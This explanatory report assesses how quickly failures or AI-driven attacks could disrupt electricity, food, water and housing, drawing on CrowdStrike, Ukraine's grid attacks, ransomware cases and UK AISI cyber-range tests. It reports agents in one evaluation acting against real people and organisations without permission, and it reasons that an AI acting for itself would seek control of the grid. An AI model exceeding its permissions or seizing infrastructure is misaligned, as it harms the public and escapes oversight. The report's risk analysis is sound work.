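The CrowdStrike failure stopped computers while the electricity stayed on. CrowdStrike, an American security company, frequently updates the protective software on its customers' machines. At 04:09 UTC it released a faulty update for Windows. According to the company's analysis, the update made the software try to read 21 values when only 20 existed, and trying to read the missing one crashed the whole computer.

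It was early afternoon in Sydney, early morning in Madrid and just after midnight in New York. CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of them belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres, so the effects were large relative to the number of machines. Some shops could take only cash, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

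Computers running other operating systems were unaffected, as were Windows machines that had been switched off during those 78 minutes. The internet also kept working, but many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download a fix. Someone had to restart each of these in a special mode and delete the file. At 15 minutes per machine, fixing 8.5 million machines would take more than 2 million hours of work. CrowdStrike said about 97% of its Windows installations were running again after six days, and about 99% after ten.

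A software fault can therefore spread worldwide in an hour or so and take over a week to repair, even when the cause is known the same morning and nobody is resisting the repair, as an attacker would. But an attacker would first have to gain the trusted access that CrowdStrike already had to all those machines.

### The attack on Ukraine's grid in 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, hackers cut off electricity supplied by three regional power companies in Ukraine. American investigators who visited afterwards reported that the hackers hit all three companies within 30 minutes of each other and left about 225,000 customers without power. In 2020 the US Department of Justice charged officers of Russian military intelligence over the attack.

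The outage happened quickly but took long preparation, as the intruders had probably been inside the companies' networks for at least six months. They reached only part of the system. Ukraine's national transmission grid kept running, so the companies had a live supply to reconnect to and did not need a black start.

Crews went to the substations and closed the switches by hand, and electricity returned within one to six hours. The companies' control systems took far longer to repair. Two months later, the investigators reported that all three companies were still operating under constraints and doing more work by hand than before.

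| | Iberia, 2025 | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Ukraine, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Chain of disconnections from high voltage | Faulty software update | Deliberate attack |
| Time to spread | 27 seconds | 78 minutes | About 30 minutes, after months of preparation |
| Scale | 50 to 60 million people | 8.5 million computers | 225,000 customers |
| Recovery | 99.95% of Spanish demand in 18.5 hours | 97% in 6 days | Supply in up to 6 hours, control systems in months |
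| What kept working | Hospitals with generators, grids in neighbouring countries | Electricity, phones, other kinds of computer | The national transmission grid, manual switches |

How fast each failure spread was a poor guide to how long the repair took. The Iberian blackout spread fastest and affected the most people, but ended sooner than the CrowdStrike failure. Repair time depended more on how many sites people had to visit in person. The only deliberate attack of the three was also the smallest, which is mild evidence that causing a large failure on purpose is hard. Three cases can't establish that, especially since all of them happened before AI agents could do much hacking.

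### What would turn hours into weeks

A grid whose equipment is intact can usually restart within a day or two. A lasting blackout requires a problem that crews can't fix by closing a switch, and the usual example is destroyed transformers. The largest, which link power stations and long-distance lines to the rest of the grid, can weigh hundreds of tonnes and are often built to order. In 2024 the US National Infrastructure Advisory Council put the wait for a large transformer at 80 to 210 weeks, or roughly one and a half to four years.

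Operators can restore power without waiting for a new transformer, because they keep spares and can send electricity by other routes. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. Repairs took 27 days, but the operator rerouted power and avoided a large blackout. A transformer shortage becomes serious only when more transformers are destroyed than spares and other routes can cover.

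In 2015, hackers cut power to parts of Ukraine for hours. Since October 2022, Russian missiles and drones have destroyed transformers and power stations, and people in many regions have had months of scheduled power cuts. Causing this damage took a large armed force and repeated strikes, and crews still restored much of the supply between attacks.

It is less clear whether an attacker could do similar damage through computers alone. In a US government experiment in 2007, researchers wrecked a diesel generator using only digital commands, so such damage is possible in principle. But destroying one machine in a planned test is much easier than destroying hundreds of different ones, each with its own protective devices, while staff try to intervene.

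Other problems could prolong an outage. Backup batteries at substations might run down before power returned, leaving crews without the controls they need for a restart. Neighbouring countries might lose power at the same time, as Spain, Portugal's only neighbour, did. An attacker might strike again during the restart, when the powered sections of the grid are small and easy to disrupt. Each of these could add days, but an outage would probably last for weeks only if several happened together or physical damage was widespread.

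### What tests show about AI and such attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models in cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model must complete a long series of steps to reach a goal. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) says the institute uses ranges because ordinary hacking puzzles are too simple and unrealistic and rarely include monitoring by defenders. The institute's ranges have a mixture of operating systems, realistic network layouts and some defensive tools.

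One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step break-in at a company. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete it, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Cooling Tower, the range closest to this section's subject, simulates an industrial control system, a computer system that operates machinery. No model had completed it when GPT-5.5 was tested.

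That appears to have changed soon afterwards. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that, in an update of 13 May 2026, Claude Mythos became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in about 3 of 10 attempts, and finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The site relayed these figures without seeing the institute's own publication, so they need confirmation. With only ten attempts, three successes are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

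As with the 20-step research project described earlier, a small gain in reliability can change these results abruptly. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, a model would need about 95% success per step to finish 2 attempts in 10, and about 98% to finish 6 in 10. So when no model finished Cooling Tower in one month, there was little reason to expect the same result the next month.

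The ranges measure only part of a real attack. A range has a clear goal that its designers know is reachable, while a real utility has old equipment, undocumented changes and staff who know what normal readings look like. A model that can control one simulated plant could not necessarily disrupt a national grid. Spain's grid also went through voltage disturbances on 22 and 24 April without collapsing, so even someone who caused such a disturbance could not count on a collapse like the one on 28 April.

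Some of these limits may make AI look less dangerous than it is. A person with experience of industrial equipment could guide a model past the point where it gets stuck, and an attacker can run hundreds of attempts against different targets. Test environments also aren't guaranteed to contain the AI being tested. AISI has disclosed that during one of its routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission.

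A joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, was weaker at cyber tasks than the leading closed American models. Attackers who want the best abilities therefore still have to steal a closed model or use one through a service whose operator might notice them. Open-weight models are improving too, so this obstacle may last only months.

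### AI in defence and repair

Defenders can use the same abilities to find weaknesses before attackers do. The Spanish inquiry reported that some companies didn't check continuously for vulnerabilities, which is repetitive work that an AI could do cheaply. According to Intertek's *Putting Frontier AI to the Test* (2026), the British government ran a pilot in 2026, with AISI among those involved, to test whether the most advanced AI could help protect public-sector systems. The technology news site DIGIT describes a tool that could let infrastructure operators examine suspicious files in isolation and get a report on what the files are designed to do. These examples show that defenders have started this work, but not that they are ahead of attackers.

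Finding a weakness is often quicker than fixing it. An office computer can install an update overnight, but an engineer may have to wait for a planned shutdown to update the equipment that controls a power station. If AI speeds up the discovery of weaknesses more than their repair, attackers have the advantage in the meantime, even if Barak is right about the long run.

Utilities have some advantages over an intruder. They own the equipment, can cut off remote access and can send someone to operate a switch by hand. They also need to catch the intruder only once before the damage is done. The months of preparation in Ukraine therefore matter as much as the 30 minutes of attack. An AI that cut six months of preparation to a week would remove most of the time available for detection, even if the blackout itself spread no faster.

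Faster defence can also make a failure much smaller. If an automatic monitor had noticed the CrowdStrike crashes and stopped the update after 5 minutes instead of 78, only about 545,000 computers would have crashed, assuming they downloaded the file at a steady rate. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such updates in stages, which gives much of the same protection without advanced AI. In Spain, faster automatic voltage control might have helped on 28 April. ENTSO-E says the solutions it recommends are already technically feasible.

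But each switch put under computer control adds one that an intruder might reach. Ukraine's crews recovered quickly because they could still run substations by hand. A utility that automates its controls and then lets its manual skills and staff numbers decline would respond faster to ordinary faults but recover more slowly from a successful attack. Keeping those skills and staff alongside the automation costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

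AI would probably help less with repair than with prevention. It could work out the best order in which to reconnect grid islands, or guide an inexperienced worker through fixing a crashed computer. It could not have made Portugal's black-start plants succeed at the first attempt, driven crews to Spanish substations or built a transformer. Regular tests of black-start plants would deal with the delay in Portugal, and ENTSO-E's panel recommends improving these tests.

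### Sudden disruption and lasting loss

Ordinary faults have cut power to two countries in 27 seconds and disabled 8.5 million computers in 78 minutes. To cause a comparable failure on purpose, an AI would need more skill and access than the cyber range results demonstrate, but it would not need a new kind of technology. During such a failure, people would have to manage for hours or days with whatever food, heat and cash they had.

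Causing a lasting outage is much harder, because the attacker would have to destroy equipment in many places or keep blocking the restart even after operators had disconnected their computers and sent out crews. Blocking the restart would be easier in a country that relied on thousands of remotely controlled solar and wind plants and had few engineers. No past case shows an attacker doing this for weeks by digital means alone, but no attacker so far has had the abilities that a fast takeoff would bring.

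A long blackout would also be a problem for an AI acting for itself, because it runs on electricity. Data centres have backup generators, but these typically have only a few days' fuel, and the blackout would interrupt deliveries. Unless the AI controlled a separate power supply and the people or robots to maintain it, its own computers would shut down. It would therefore have a strong reason to seek control of the grid and keep it running. A person using AI for sabotage might not have that reason to avoid causing a blackout.

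## Food and water

A household that loses electricity for a day can usually eat from its cupboards. By the second week of an outage, whether it can eat depends on how much food is in the supply chain and whether anyone can still transport it. Most of that food is far from the kitchen, as grain in silos and animals on farms, and supermarkets keep very little on site.

### Stocks from silo to shop

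US government surveys measure food stocks at several stages of supply. The Department of Agriculture found about 850 million bushels of wheat in storage on 1 June 2025, close to the lowest point of the year because the new harvest was only beginning. Americans eat about 970 million bushels a year, mostly as flour, so the stored wheat would have lasted them roughly 320 days if none had been exported or fed to animals. According to the Census Bureau, grocery wholesalers in recent years have held stocks equal to about two thirds of a month's sales, and food retailers about four fifths.

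| Stage in the United States | Approximate stock | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat in storage | 320 days of human use | Mills, bakeries, transport |
| Grocery wholesalers | 20 days of sales | Ordering systems, lorries, drivers |
| Food retailers, including their warehouses | 24 days of sales | Deliveries to shops, tills, staff |

The retail figure also covers non-food goods such as shampoo, and it averages tins that can stay in stock for months with milk that a shop replaces every day or two.

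For Britain, official sources describe a similar pattern but give few numbers. *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, says that just-in-time retailers hold little or no stock on site. Manufacturers and cold stores hold some, and about half of the food eaten in Britain passes through refrigerated storage and transport. Some companies have begun to hold extra stock "just in case", but the UK Government's *United Kingdom Food Security Report 2024* (2024) has no data on how many, and perishable food can't be stockpiled for long.

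On the American figures, total food stocks would last far longer than the three days people often claim for a city, or the "nine meals" said to separate society from anarchy. Three days is reasonable for the bread and salad on a supermarket's shelves. A city's figure also depends on where its boundary lies, because a warehouse just outside doesn't count, even if its lorries reach the shops in 20 minutes.

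Large stocks of grain don't guarantee meals, because people can't eat unmilled wheat. Finland's government owns about nine months' worth of grain, which private companies store under contract. Sweden has started to build a similar reserve and is considering mobile mills to process it. It is also testing mobile generators for important food businesses. Britain has no strategic food stockpile and doesn't require wholesalers or distributors to hold a reserve, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.K. is 'Sleepwalking' Toward Supply Chain Crisis*.

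Britain also depends on a few routes for imported food. It produces about 60% of the food it consumes, measured by value, and the ferry and tunnel crossings near Dover carry 42% of its imported dairy products and eggs and 39% of its imported meat. These foods are the hardest to stockpile.

### Days of cover

How long a stock lasts depends on how fast people buy and on how much still arrives:

days of cover = stock ÷ (daily purchases − daily resupply)

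The table applies this to an imaginary shop that holds enough stock for four days of normal sales. The figures are illustrative. A value of 1 means a normal day's sales.

| Daily purchases | Daily deliveries | Days until the shop is empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 16 |

If customers buy twice as much as usual, the shop runs out in 4 days even when every lorry arrives, just as it would if deliveries stopped and customers bought their usual amount. A rumour about an AI attack could therefore empty shelves without any attack on the food supply. Limits on purchases make the stock last longer. With deliveries at half their normal level, holding customers to three quarters of what they usually buy makes it last 16 days instead of 8. If purchases fall to the level of deliveries, the shop doesn't run out.

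Panic buying moves food from shops into kitchens, so a town has as much food as before. But people who were at work, or who couldn't afford two weeks' food at once, find the shelves empty, and an average for the whole town wouldn't show their shortage.

### Treated water

Water companies can keep raw water in reservoirs for months, but they store far less treated water. A design standard from a group of American states around the Great Lakes sets the minimum for treated storage at one average day's use, for systems that don't have to supply fire hydrants. If people halved their use, that supply would last somewhat less than two days, because leaks would continue at much the same rate. Treatment needs electricity and regular chemical deliveries.

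Tankers and bottles can replace pipes more easily in one town than in a large city. English water companies must be able to provide at least 10 litres per person per day when the pipes fail. People normally use about 140 litres, and 10 is too little to flush toilets normally. For a town of 100,000, the minimum comes to a million litres a day, or 50 loads in tankers that carry 20,000 litres. A city of a million would need 500 loads a day.

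In August 2022, the main treatment plant in Jackson, Mississippi, failed after heavy rain and years of poor maintenance, and about 150,000 people lost reliable running water. The damage was physical, and pressure took about a week to return. Residents had to boil their water for ten days more. In November 2023, hackers took over the controller of a pumping station at a smaller utility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, but customers kept their water because the pumps still worked and staff knew how to run them manually.

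### Cyberattacks on food companies

A ransomware attack in 2021 showed how a food company copes when its computers fail. On 30 May, the meat processor JBS discovered the ransomware on its servers. It closed its American beef plants, which handled about a fifth of the country's cattle, and stopped work in Australia too. On 1 June, American meatpackers slaughtered about 94,000 cattle, 22% fewer than a week earlier, according to the Department of Agriculture. The drop was close to JBS's whole share, so other companies had not yet made up the difference.

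Nearly all the plants were working again by 3 June. JBS had intact backups of its data, and it also paid the attackers $11 million. The company said it had lost less than one day's production. Beef already in cold stores and shops was enough to cover the gap. A longer closure would also have caused trouble on farms, because cattle keep eating and growing when nobody can slaughter them.

The attack on United Natural Foods (UNFI), a wholesaler that supplies Whole Foods and many other American grocers, lasted longer. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the intrusion on 5 June 2025 disrupted deliveries to shops across the country and forced UNFI to process orders by hand. Its main electronic ordering systems came back about three weeks later. UNFI estimated that it lost $350 million to $400 million in sales, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts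 Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025). Extra labour, spoiled food and inefficient manual work cost another $20 million.

UNFI sold about $7.7 billion of goods that quarter, or roughly $85 million a day, so the loss equaled four to five days of sales. If nearly all of it fell within the three weeks, about four fifths of the normal volume still reached customers. People with telephones and paper lists kept most of the food moving, though slowly and at extra cost.

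British retailers suffered similar attacks that spring. Marks & Spencer stopped taking online orders for clothing and household goods for more than six weeks. Its food shops stayed open, but some shelves were empty, and more food went to waste because staff were tracking deliveries by hand. The Co-op shut down parts of its network to keep intruders out, which disrupted its ordering and left gaps on the shelves of many shops for weeks. It sent extra stock to remote branches, including some on Scottish islands where people had few other places to buy food.

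Nationally, customers could shop elsewhere. The National Audit Office found that Britain's food supply remained broadly sufficient through these attacks and other recent shocks, mostly without government help, because companies could change suppliers, transport and sales outlets. But the effect on an island was much greater than its share of national sales would suggest.

This kind of substitution depends on most companies being unharmed. Suppose a retailer with 5% of the market loses half its deliveries. Its rivals can replace the missing food by selling 2.6% more, which they might hardly notice. If the retailer has 30% of the market, they need to sell 21% more, about the same increase as in a busy holiday week. If every large retailer loses half its deliveries at once, no rival can make up the difference. One AI system could cause this by attacking many companies, and none of these cases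 involved such a widespread loss.

### Few warehouses and fewer systems

Tim Lang, a professor of food policy who studied British preparedness for the National Preparedness Commission, worries about this kind of shared failure. Using figures from company websites, *Just in Case* (Lang, Neumann and So, 2025) estimates that about 131 distribution centres supply some 12,300 shops, or roughly one for every 94. Tesco, which accounts for nearly a third of food sales in British shops, relies on only 20 centres.

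If Tesco's 20 centres were equal in size, a fire at one would remove about 1.6% of Britain's retail food supply, and neighbouring centres could cover part of that. A fault in software that all 20 share could affect nearly a third of the supply. Concentration is therefore more dangerous in the computer systems than in the buildings.

Lang and his co-authors list 20 threats to food supply, including attacks on software and satellites, power cuts and ransomware. They argue that British plans deal mainly with companies and supply routes, with little on what the public would do. They criticise the government for advising people in 2024 to keep three days of food at home without helping those who couldn't afford to. They want local committees to plan for food emergencies. They also want an inventory of useful local resources, such as the kitchens and skills of festival caterers, and a move from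 "just in time" towards "just in case".

The list shows what could happen but doesn't estimate how likely each event is, and much of the evidence comes from anonymous interviews with people in the industry. Those interviews can go out of date quickly. One transport association told the researchers that its sector had not yet had cyber problems. Three months after the report came out, ransomware hit Peter Green Chilled, which delivers refrigerated food to British supermarkets.

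Official findings support part of the argument. The food supply has held up so far, but it has never faced a catastrophic event, according to the National Audit Office. A national exercise in 2023 simulated a total power cut and showed that many departments' plans were insufficient. In 2024 the environment department decided that a full emergency food plan would cost too much for such an unlikely event. It is now preparing a more basic plan and is only beginning to record which warehouses are critical.

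Buying an extra week's food for British households would be a one-off cost of roughly 2.8 billion pounds at shop prices, or around 40 pounds per person, before storage and waste. This is based on the 148 billion pounds that households spent on food in 2025, about 405 million a day. The stock would have to be mostly dry, tinned and frozen food. It would cover the whole shortfall in a three-week attack like the one on UNFI, with four fifths of deliveries still arriving, but would be much less use in a disruption that lasted a year.

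### If electricity or industry failed for a year

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research group that studies global catastrophes, has modelled such long disruptions. Its paper *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2023) assumes that electricity grids fail around the world, which stops most industry. The cause might be a solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a pandemic or a cyberattack. The paper uses a statistical model to estimate how much maize, rice, soya and wheat farmers could grow as fertiliser, pesticides and fuel ran out.

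In the first year, farmers ration their remaining stocks of industrial inputs, and yields fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once the stocks are gone, yields are 35% to 48% lower than today. Some regions in Europe, the Americas and Asia lose up to 75%, while most African countries lose less because their farms already use fewer industrial inputs. Soya does relatively well at first because bacteria in its roots supply nitrogen.

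A model of this kind estimates what would happen to a farm without fertiliser largely from data on places that use less of it now. A farmer in Iowa who suddenly lost tractors and chemicals might do worse than that comparison suggests, because people who have always farmed without them have the tools and experience to do so. The model also doesn't estimate whether anyone could harvest, mill and deliver the crop. In Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?*, the researchers say they need better data on how trade, production and the economy would react.

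If yields fell by 35%, fewer than 35% of people might starve, because the world feeds about a third of its cereals to animals. People could eat much of that grain if they slaughtered the animals early and could move the grain to where people live. Britain also uses most of its imported soya as animal feed. Diverting feed to people would save many lives in the model's milder cases, but it would have to be organised while communications were poor.

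*Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) models five linked kinds of infrastructure, using Venezuela's 2019 blackouts as a case study. It predicts that a cyberattack on the American grid would seriously disrupt food supplies, but that fair distribution might prevent famine. Famine could be widespread if an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion damaged so much equipment that recovery took a year.

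Venezuela is an imperfect guide to the United States because it already had severe shortages before the blackout, so its people had smaller reserves but more practice at coping. The contrast between the two predictions is still believable, because stored supplies run out in the second case and may not in the first.

### What AI could improve within days

Food companies can redirect deliveries or change recipes without waiting for a new harvest. When sunflower oil from Ukraine became scarce in 2022, British manufacturers replaced some of it with rapeseed oil. Livestock farmers can also substitute one cereal for another once someone has recalculated the feed mixture. An AI could do such calculations for thousands of products in an afternoon, although factories would still have to change labels and check for allergens.

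Forecasts can spread almost as quickly. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers, up to four weeks ahead. The farmers already had phones, so the ministry could reach them without installing anything. A good forecast can save seed that would have died in a dry spell, but farmers still have to wait for the rain.

Grocers have used AI to help order stock for years. The British supermarket Morrisons uses software from Blue Yonder to predict what each shop will sell. Blue Yonder has claimed, based on its own figures, that this cut gaps on shelves by up to 30% and reduced shops' stock by two to three days' worth. If the figures are right, shops have fewer gaps in an ordinary week but would run out sooner if deliveries stopped. In the imaginary shop with four days of stock, losing two of them would halve all the times in the earlier table.

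Better ordering by shops can also reduce waste, which makes more food available without a new harvest. But Lang and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that, in rich countries, shops waste 13 kilograms of food per person per year and households waste 81. Even perfect ordering in every shop would not reduce household waste. For that, people would have to plan meals differently or follow an AI's suggestions, and habits usually change more slowly than software.

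New warehouses take longer to build than new software. The American grocer Kroger agreed in 2018 to use automated warehouses from the British company Ocado, and the first opened in 2021. In November 2025 Kroger announced that it would close three of them because they had not met its financial expectations. More capable robots might have prevented the closures, but they would not have eliminated the three years between the agreement and the first delivery.

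### What has to wait for a season

Farms can adopt some AI tools without changing how plants or animals grow. John Deere sells sprayers that use cameras to recognise weeds and spray only those. The company says they reduced herbicide use by nearly half across 5 million acres in 2025. Using less herbicide lowers costs and makes a scarce supply last longer, but it doesn't make the crop ripen sooner.

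The waiting times below are typical of current farming and construction.

| Product | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Lettuce | 5 to 8 weeks from sowing |
| Chicken | 8 to 9 weeks from laying the egg to slaughter |
| Pork | 10 months from mating |
| Winter wheat in England | 10 months from sowing |
| Beef | 2 to 3 years from mating |
| New ammonia plant for fertiliser | 3 years or more to build |

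Planting seasons can add further delay. Suppose that in November, just after English farmers have sown their wheat, an AI discovers how to raise yields by 10%. If the method needs different seed, they must wait until the following October to sow it and until the next August to harvest it, 21 months after the discovery. Farmers in the southern hemisphere, or those who sow in spring, could benefit sooner. Advice about watering or spraying might help wheat already in the ground.

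Even the faster-breeding animals are hard to multiply quickly. A farmer who wants more chickens than the existing flock can supply has to raise more breeding hens, which take about six months to start laying. New crop varieties often take ten years to develop. Researchers can shorten the breeding stage by using long hours of artificial light to grow up to six generations a year, and AI could choose better parents for each cross. Researchers would still want to test how the plants cope with real weather, pests and soil before a country depends on them for its harvest.

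Fertiliser depends on large chemical plants. Britain's only producer of ammonium nitrate stopped making its own ammonia in 2022 and now imports it. The closure is permanent, and the UK Government reports that it has not reduced supply. But a country that has closed its plants can increase its supply quickly only by outbidding other buyers. Losing one input can also stop the supply of others. Many ammonia plants produce carbon dioxide as a by-product, and shortages of it in 2018 and 2022 made some British food factories halt or change production and caused animal welfare problems at abattoirs.

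Food production might change much faster if it didn't depend on fields. Vertical farms grow lettuce indoors all year, but a kilogram of lettuce contains only about 150 calories, so a person would have to eat 14 kilograms a day to live on it. Microbes are more promising because they can double within hours and are rich in protein. The Finnish company Solar Foods began building a factory for microbial protein in 2021 and opened it in 2024. Its planned output of about 160 tonnes a year would meet the protein needs of roughly 6,000 people.

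An AI that could design better tanks for the microbes would still need steel, pumps and a building, and regulators would want evidence that the product was safe to eat. Requirements like these, rather than the microbes, took three years. Converting an existing factory is quicker. In work connected with ALLFED, Throup and colleagues (2022) estimated that paper mills could begin making sugar from wood about five months after a catastrophe if crews worked round the clock. This theoretical estimate assumes the crews have power, parts and food for themselves, but it suggests that the quickest route to a large new food source still takes months.

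### Automation without a fallback

The attacks of 2025 did less harm than they might have because people could still do much of the work by hand. UNFI's staff could read a paper order, walk to a shelf and load a lorry. In Ocado's most automated warehouses, robots run across the top of a grid and lift crates from stacks as many as 21 deep. Only the software records which crate holds the rice, so if it fails, a worker with a paper list can't just walk in and fetch it.

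A company can also become dependent on software without owning any robots. In November 2024, a ransomware attack on the software supplier Blue Yonder disrupted the system Morrisons used to manage fresh food in its warehouses. Morrisons had a backup process, but deliveries to its shops still suffered. An attack on one supplier can affect several supermarkets that shoppers see as independent alternatives.

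Farmers who rely on machines can lose access to information they used to gather themselves. In 2024 a cyberattack cut off a Swiss dairy farmer from the data his milking robot collected about his cows. The robot kept milking, but he did not learn in time that a pregnant cow was in trouble, and the cow and her calf died. A farmer who milked by hand might have noticed, but he would have had less time for other work, and on an ordinary day the sensors probably detect more than he would.

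Labour shortages make it expensive to keep workers in reserve. The head of a British logistics body told Lang and colleagues that the industry has to automate because drivers are getting older and recruits are hard to find. Some driving jobs would have stayed empty anyway, so automation may move food that would otherwise have waited for a driver.

A company can reduce the risk fairly cheaply while it still employs people who remember the manual process. It can print a list of stock locations each night, practise a day of paper orders and keep temperature controls that staff can operate without the network. These measures help much less once a warehouse has no aisles for people to walk down. Its software might fail in minutes, and adding the aisles back would mean rebuilding the warehouse.

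## Shelter and the speed of construction

A home can become too cold to live in within a day. A household that loses its income usually keeps its home for months, and a builder needs most of a year to finish a new home. AI could change each of these times by different amounts. The boldest claim is that AI could rebuild housing within weeks, which depends on robots that build more robots.

### Homes without heat or water

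In February 2021 a winter storm kept much of Texas below freezing for days, and the grid operator cut power to millions of customers to keep the grid from collapsing completely. In a University of Houston survey, 69% of respondents had lost electricity, for an average of 42 hours, and 49% had lost running water, for an average of 52 hours.

The state health department counted 246 deaths, Insurance Journal (2022) reports. Hypothermia killed 161 people, of whom 125 were 60 or older. The Texas Tribune (2021) reported that one man froze to death in his reclining chair. Another 25 people died because the storm worsened an existing illness, for example by interrupting dialysis or an oxygen supply. Carbon monoxide, a common danger when people run generators or burn charcoal indoors, killed 19. The rest died on icy roads, in fires, or from falls and other injuries.

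The true toll was probably higher. The department's final report (Texas DSHS, 2021) included a death only if a medical certifier had verified its link to the storm. When the official count was 151, BuzzFeed estimated that the real number was four or five times as large (cited in Texas Tribune, 2022). That would be 600 to 750 deaths, or roughly two and a half to three times the final count.

How long a home stays safe depends largely on its insulation. Suppose it is 20°C indoors and −10°C outside when the heating fails. If a draughty house loses 5% of the remaining temperature difference every hour, it cools to 8°C after 10 hours and reaches freezing after about 21. A well-insulated house that loses 1% an hour would still be at almost 10°C after 42 hours, the average Texas outage. Insulation also helps protect the building, because frozen pipes can burst and flood it. Repairs may then keep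 people out for weeks after the power returns.

In January 2024, hackers used malware to disrupt the controllers of a heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, leaving more than 600 blocks of flats without heat for almost two days in sub-zero weather. Dragos, a security company that investigated the attack, thinks the hackers may have entered the network about nine months earlier. That would mean they prepared for a long time, as attackers did before the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid.

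### Losing a home through lost income or higher rent

People who lose their jobs to AI don't lose their homes immediately. In 2024, about 55% of American adults told the Federal Reserve that they had set aside enough money to cover three months' expenses. People without savings miss a payment sooner, but their landlord or lender must still go through a legal process to evict them or foreclose.

| Process | Approximate time |
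|---|---|
| Eviction in Texas | 3 to 5 weeks from the first notice, if the tenant doesn't appeal |
| Eviction for unpaid rent in England | 3 months of arrears, 4 weeks' notice, then about 6 months in the courts |
| Foreclosure in the United States | Usually no filing until a borrower is more than 120 days behind, and about 20 months from filing to completion |

A three-month takeoff could therefore end before an American lender was allowed to file for foreclosure on the first borrower who lost a job because of it. Tenants in Texas have far less protection and could be evicted within two months of losing their income, while some homeowners could stay in their houses for two years after the same loss.

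AI could prepare a landlord's court papers in seconds, but it can't shorten a notice period set by law. Courts also have limited capacity. If a court that can hear 100 cases a week starts receiving 300, it will have a backlog of 2,000 cases after ten weeks, which is 20 weeks' work. The delay would keep tenants housed longer, although unpaid landlords might miss their own mortgage payments.

Software can also affect what tenants pay. RealPage sells a program that recommends rents to many large landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued the company. They alleged that landlords gave it confidential data on rents and occupancy, which the program used to help competitors raise rents together. RealPage denied wrongdoing. In November 2025 it agreed to a settlement that limits how the program can use competitors' private data.

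White House economists estimated in December 2024 that this kind of pricing cost tenants in the affected flats an average of $70 a month, or about 4% of an $1,800 rent. The program can change its recommendation every day, but most tenants pay a fixed rent until their lease ends. If leases last a year and end at evenly spaced times, a sudden 10% rise in new rents raises the average rent tenants pay by only 2.5% after three months. So although one program can influence thousands of seemingly independent landlords, it would need many months to price existing tenants out of a city. And if a takeoff cut incomes widely, fewer tenants could afford higher rents.

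### How long a new home takes

In 2024, an average single-family house in the United States took about nine months from permit to completion, according to the Census Bureau. Blocks of flats took around 20 months. Neither figure includes the time spent finding land and money. The times in the table are rough and vary widely between places.

| Step | Time now | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
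| Design | Weeks to months | Most of it, since software can produce and check drawings in hours |
| Permit | Days to many months | The technical check, but not a public hearing or an appeal |
| Foundations | Weeks | The waiting for crews, but not the curing of concrete |
| Frame, roof, wiring, plumbing, finishes | 5 to 7 months | The gaps between trades, and more if robots can do the work |
| Inspection and connection to services | Days to weeks | The scheduling and some inspections |

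Concrete normally reaches its specified strength after about 28 days, though builders can usually start putting weight on it sooner. Assembly can be quick. In 2002, volunteers for the charity Habitat for Humanity in Alabama put up a house in under four hours on an existing foundation. In 2021, the Chinese company Broad Group assembled a ten-storey block of flats from factory-made modules in less than 29 hours. Both teams had the parts, crew and permission ready before the timing began.

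A country can't prepare every site like that, because it doesn't have enough workers or parts. American builders finish about 1.6 million homes a year, or 31,000 a week. If the same workers finished each house in half the time by working on half as many sites at once, they would still complete 1.6 million a year. To build more homes, builders would need more workers or fewer hours of work on each home.

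Faster permits have a similarly limited effect. After the fires of January 2025 destroyed more than 16,000 buildings around Los Angeles, local authorities began testing AI software that checks rebuilding plans. A year after the fires, owners had finished only a handful of new homes. They still had to clear debris, settle with insurers and find builders.

### Growth by doubling

Robots could supply the missing workers. If a house takes 3,500 hours of labour on site, and a robot as capable as a human builder works 8,000 hours a year, one million such robots could build about 2.3 million houses a year, given enough materials. That would more than double American output. How soon there could be a million of these robots, or a billion, depends on how fast robots and factories can build more robots and factories in an industrial explosion.

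If the number of robots doubles at a steady rate, it follows the formula:

N(t) = N0 · 2^(t/T)

N0 is the starting number, t is the elapsed time and T is the doubling time. Growing from one million robots to one billion requires about ten doublings, which takes about ten years if T is a year and about ten weeks if T is a week.

The formula assumes that the first million robots already exist. In an Epoch AI report, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. At that rate, making a million would take more than 60 years. Production has been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base. Most buyers want the robots for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work.

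### Where the proposed doubling times come from

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. The second stage is fully automated factories, which could reproduce themselves about once a year with today's physical technology. In the third, tiny machines build things with atomic precision and double in number within days or weeks. *When will AI transform the physical world?* (Davidson and MacAskill) also discusses the case for weekly doubling.

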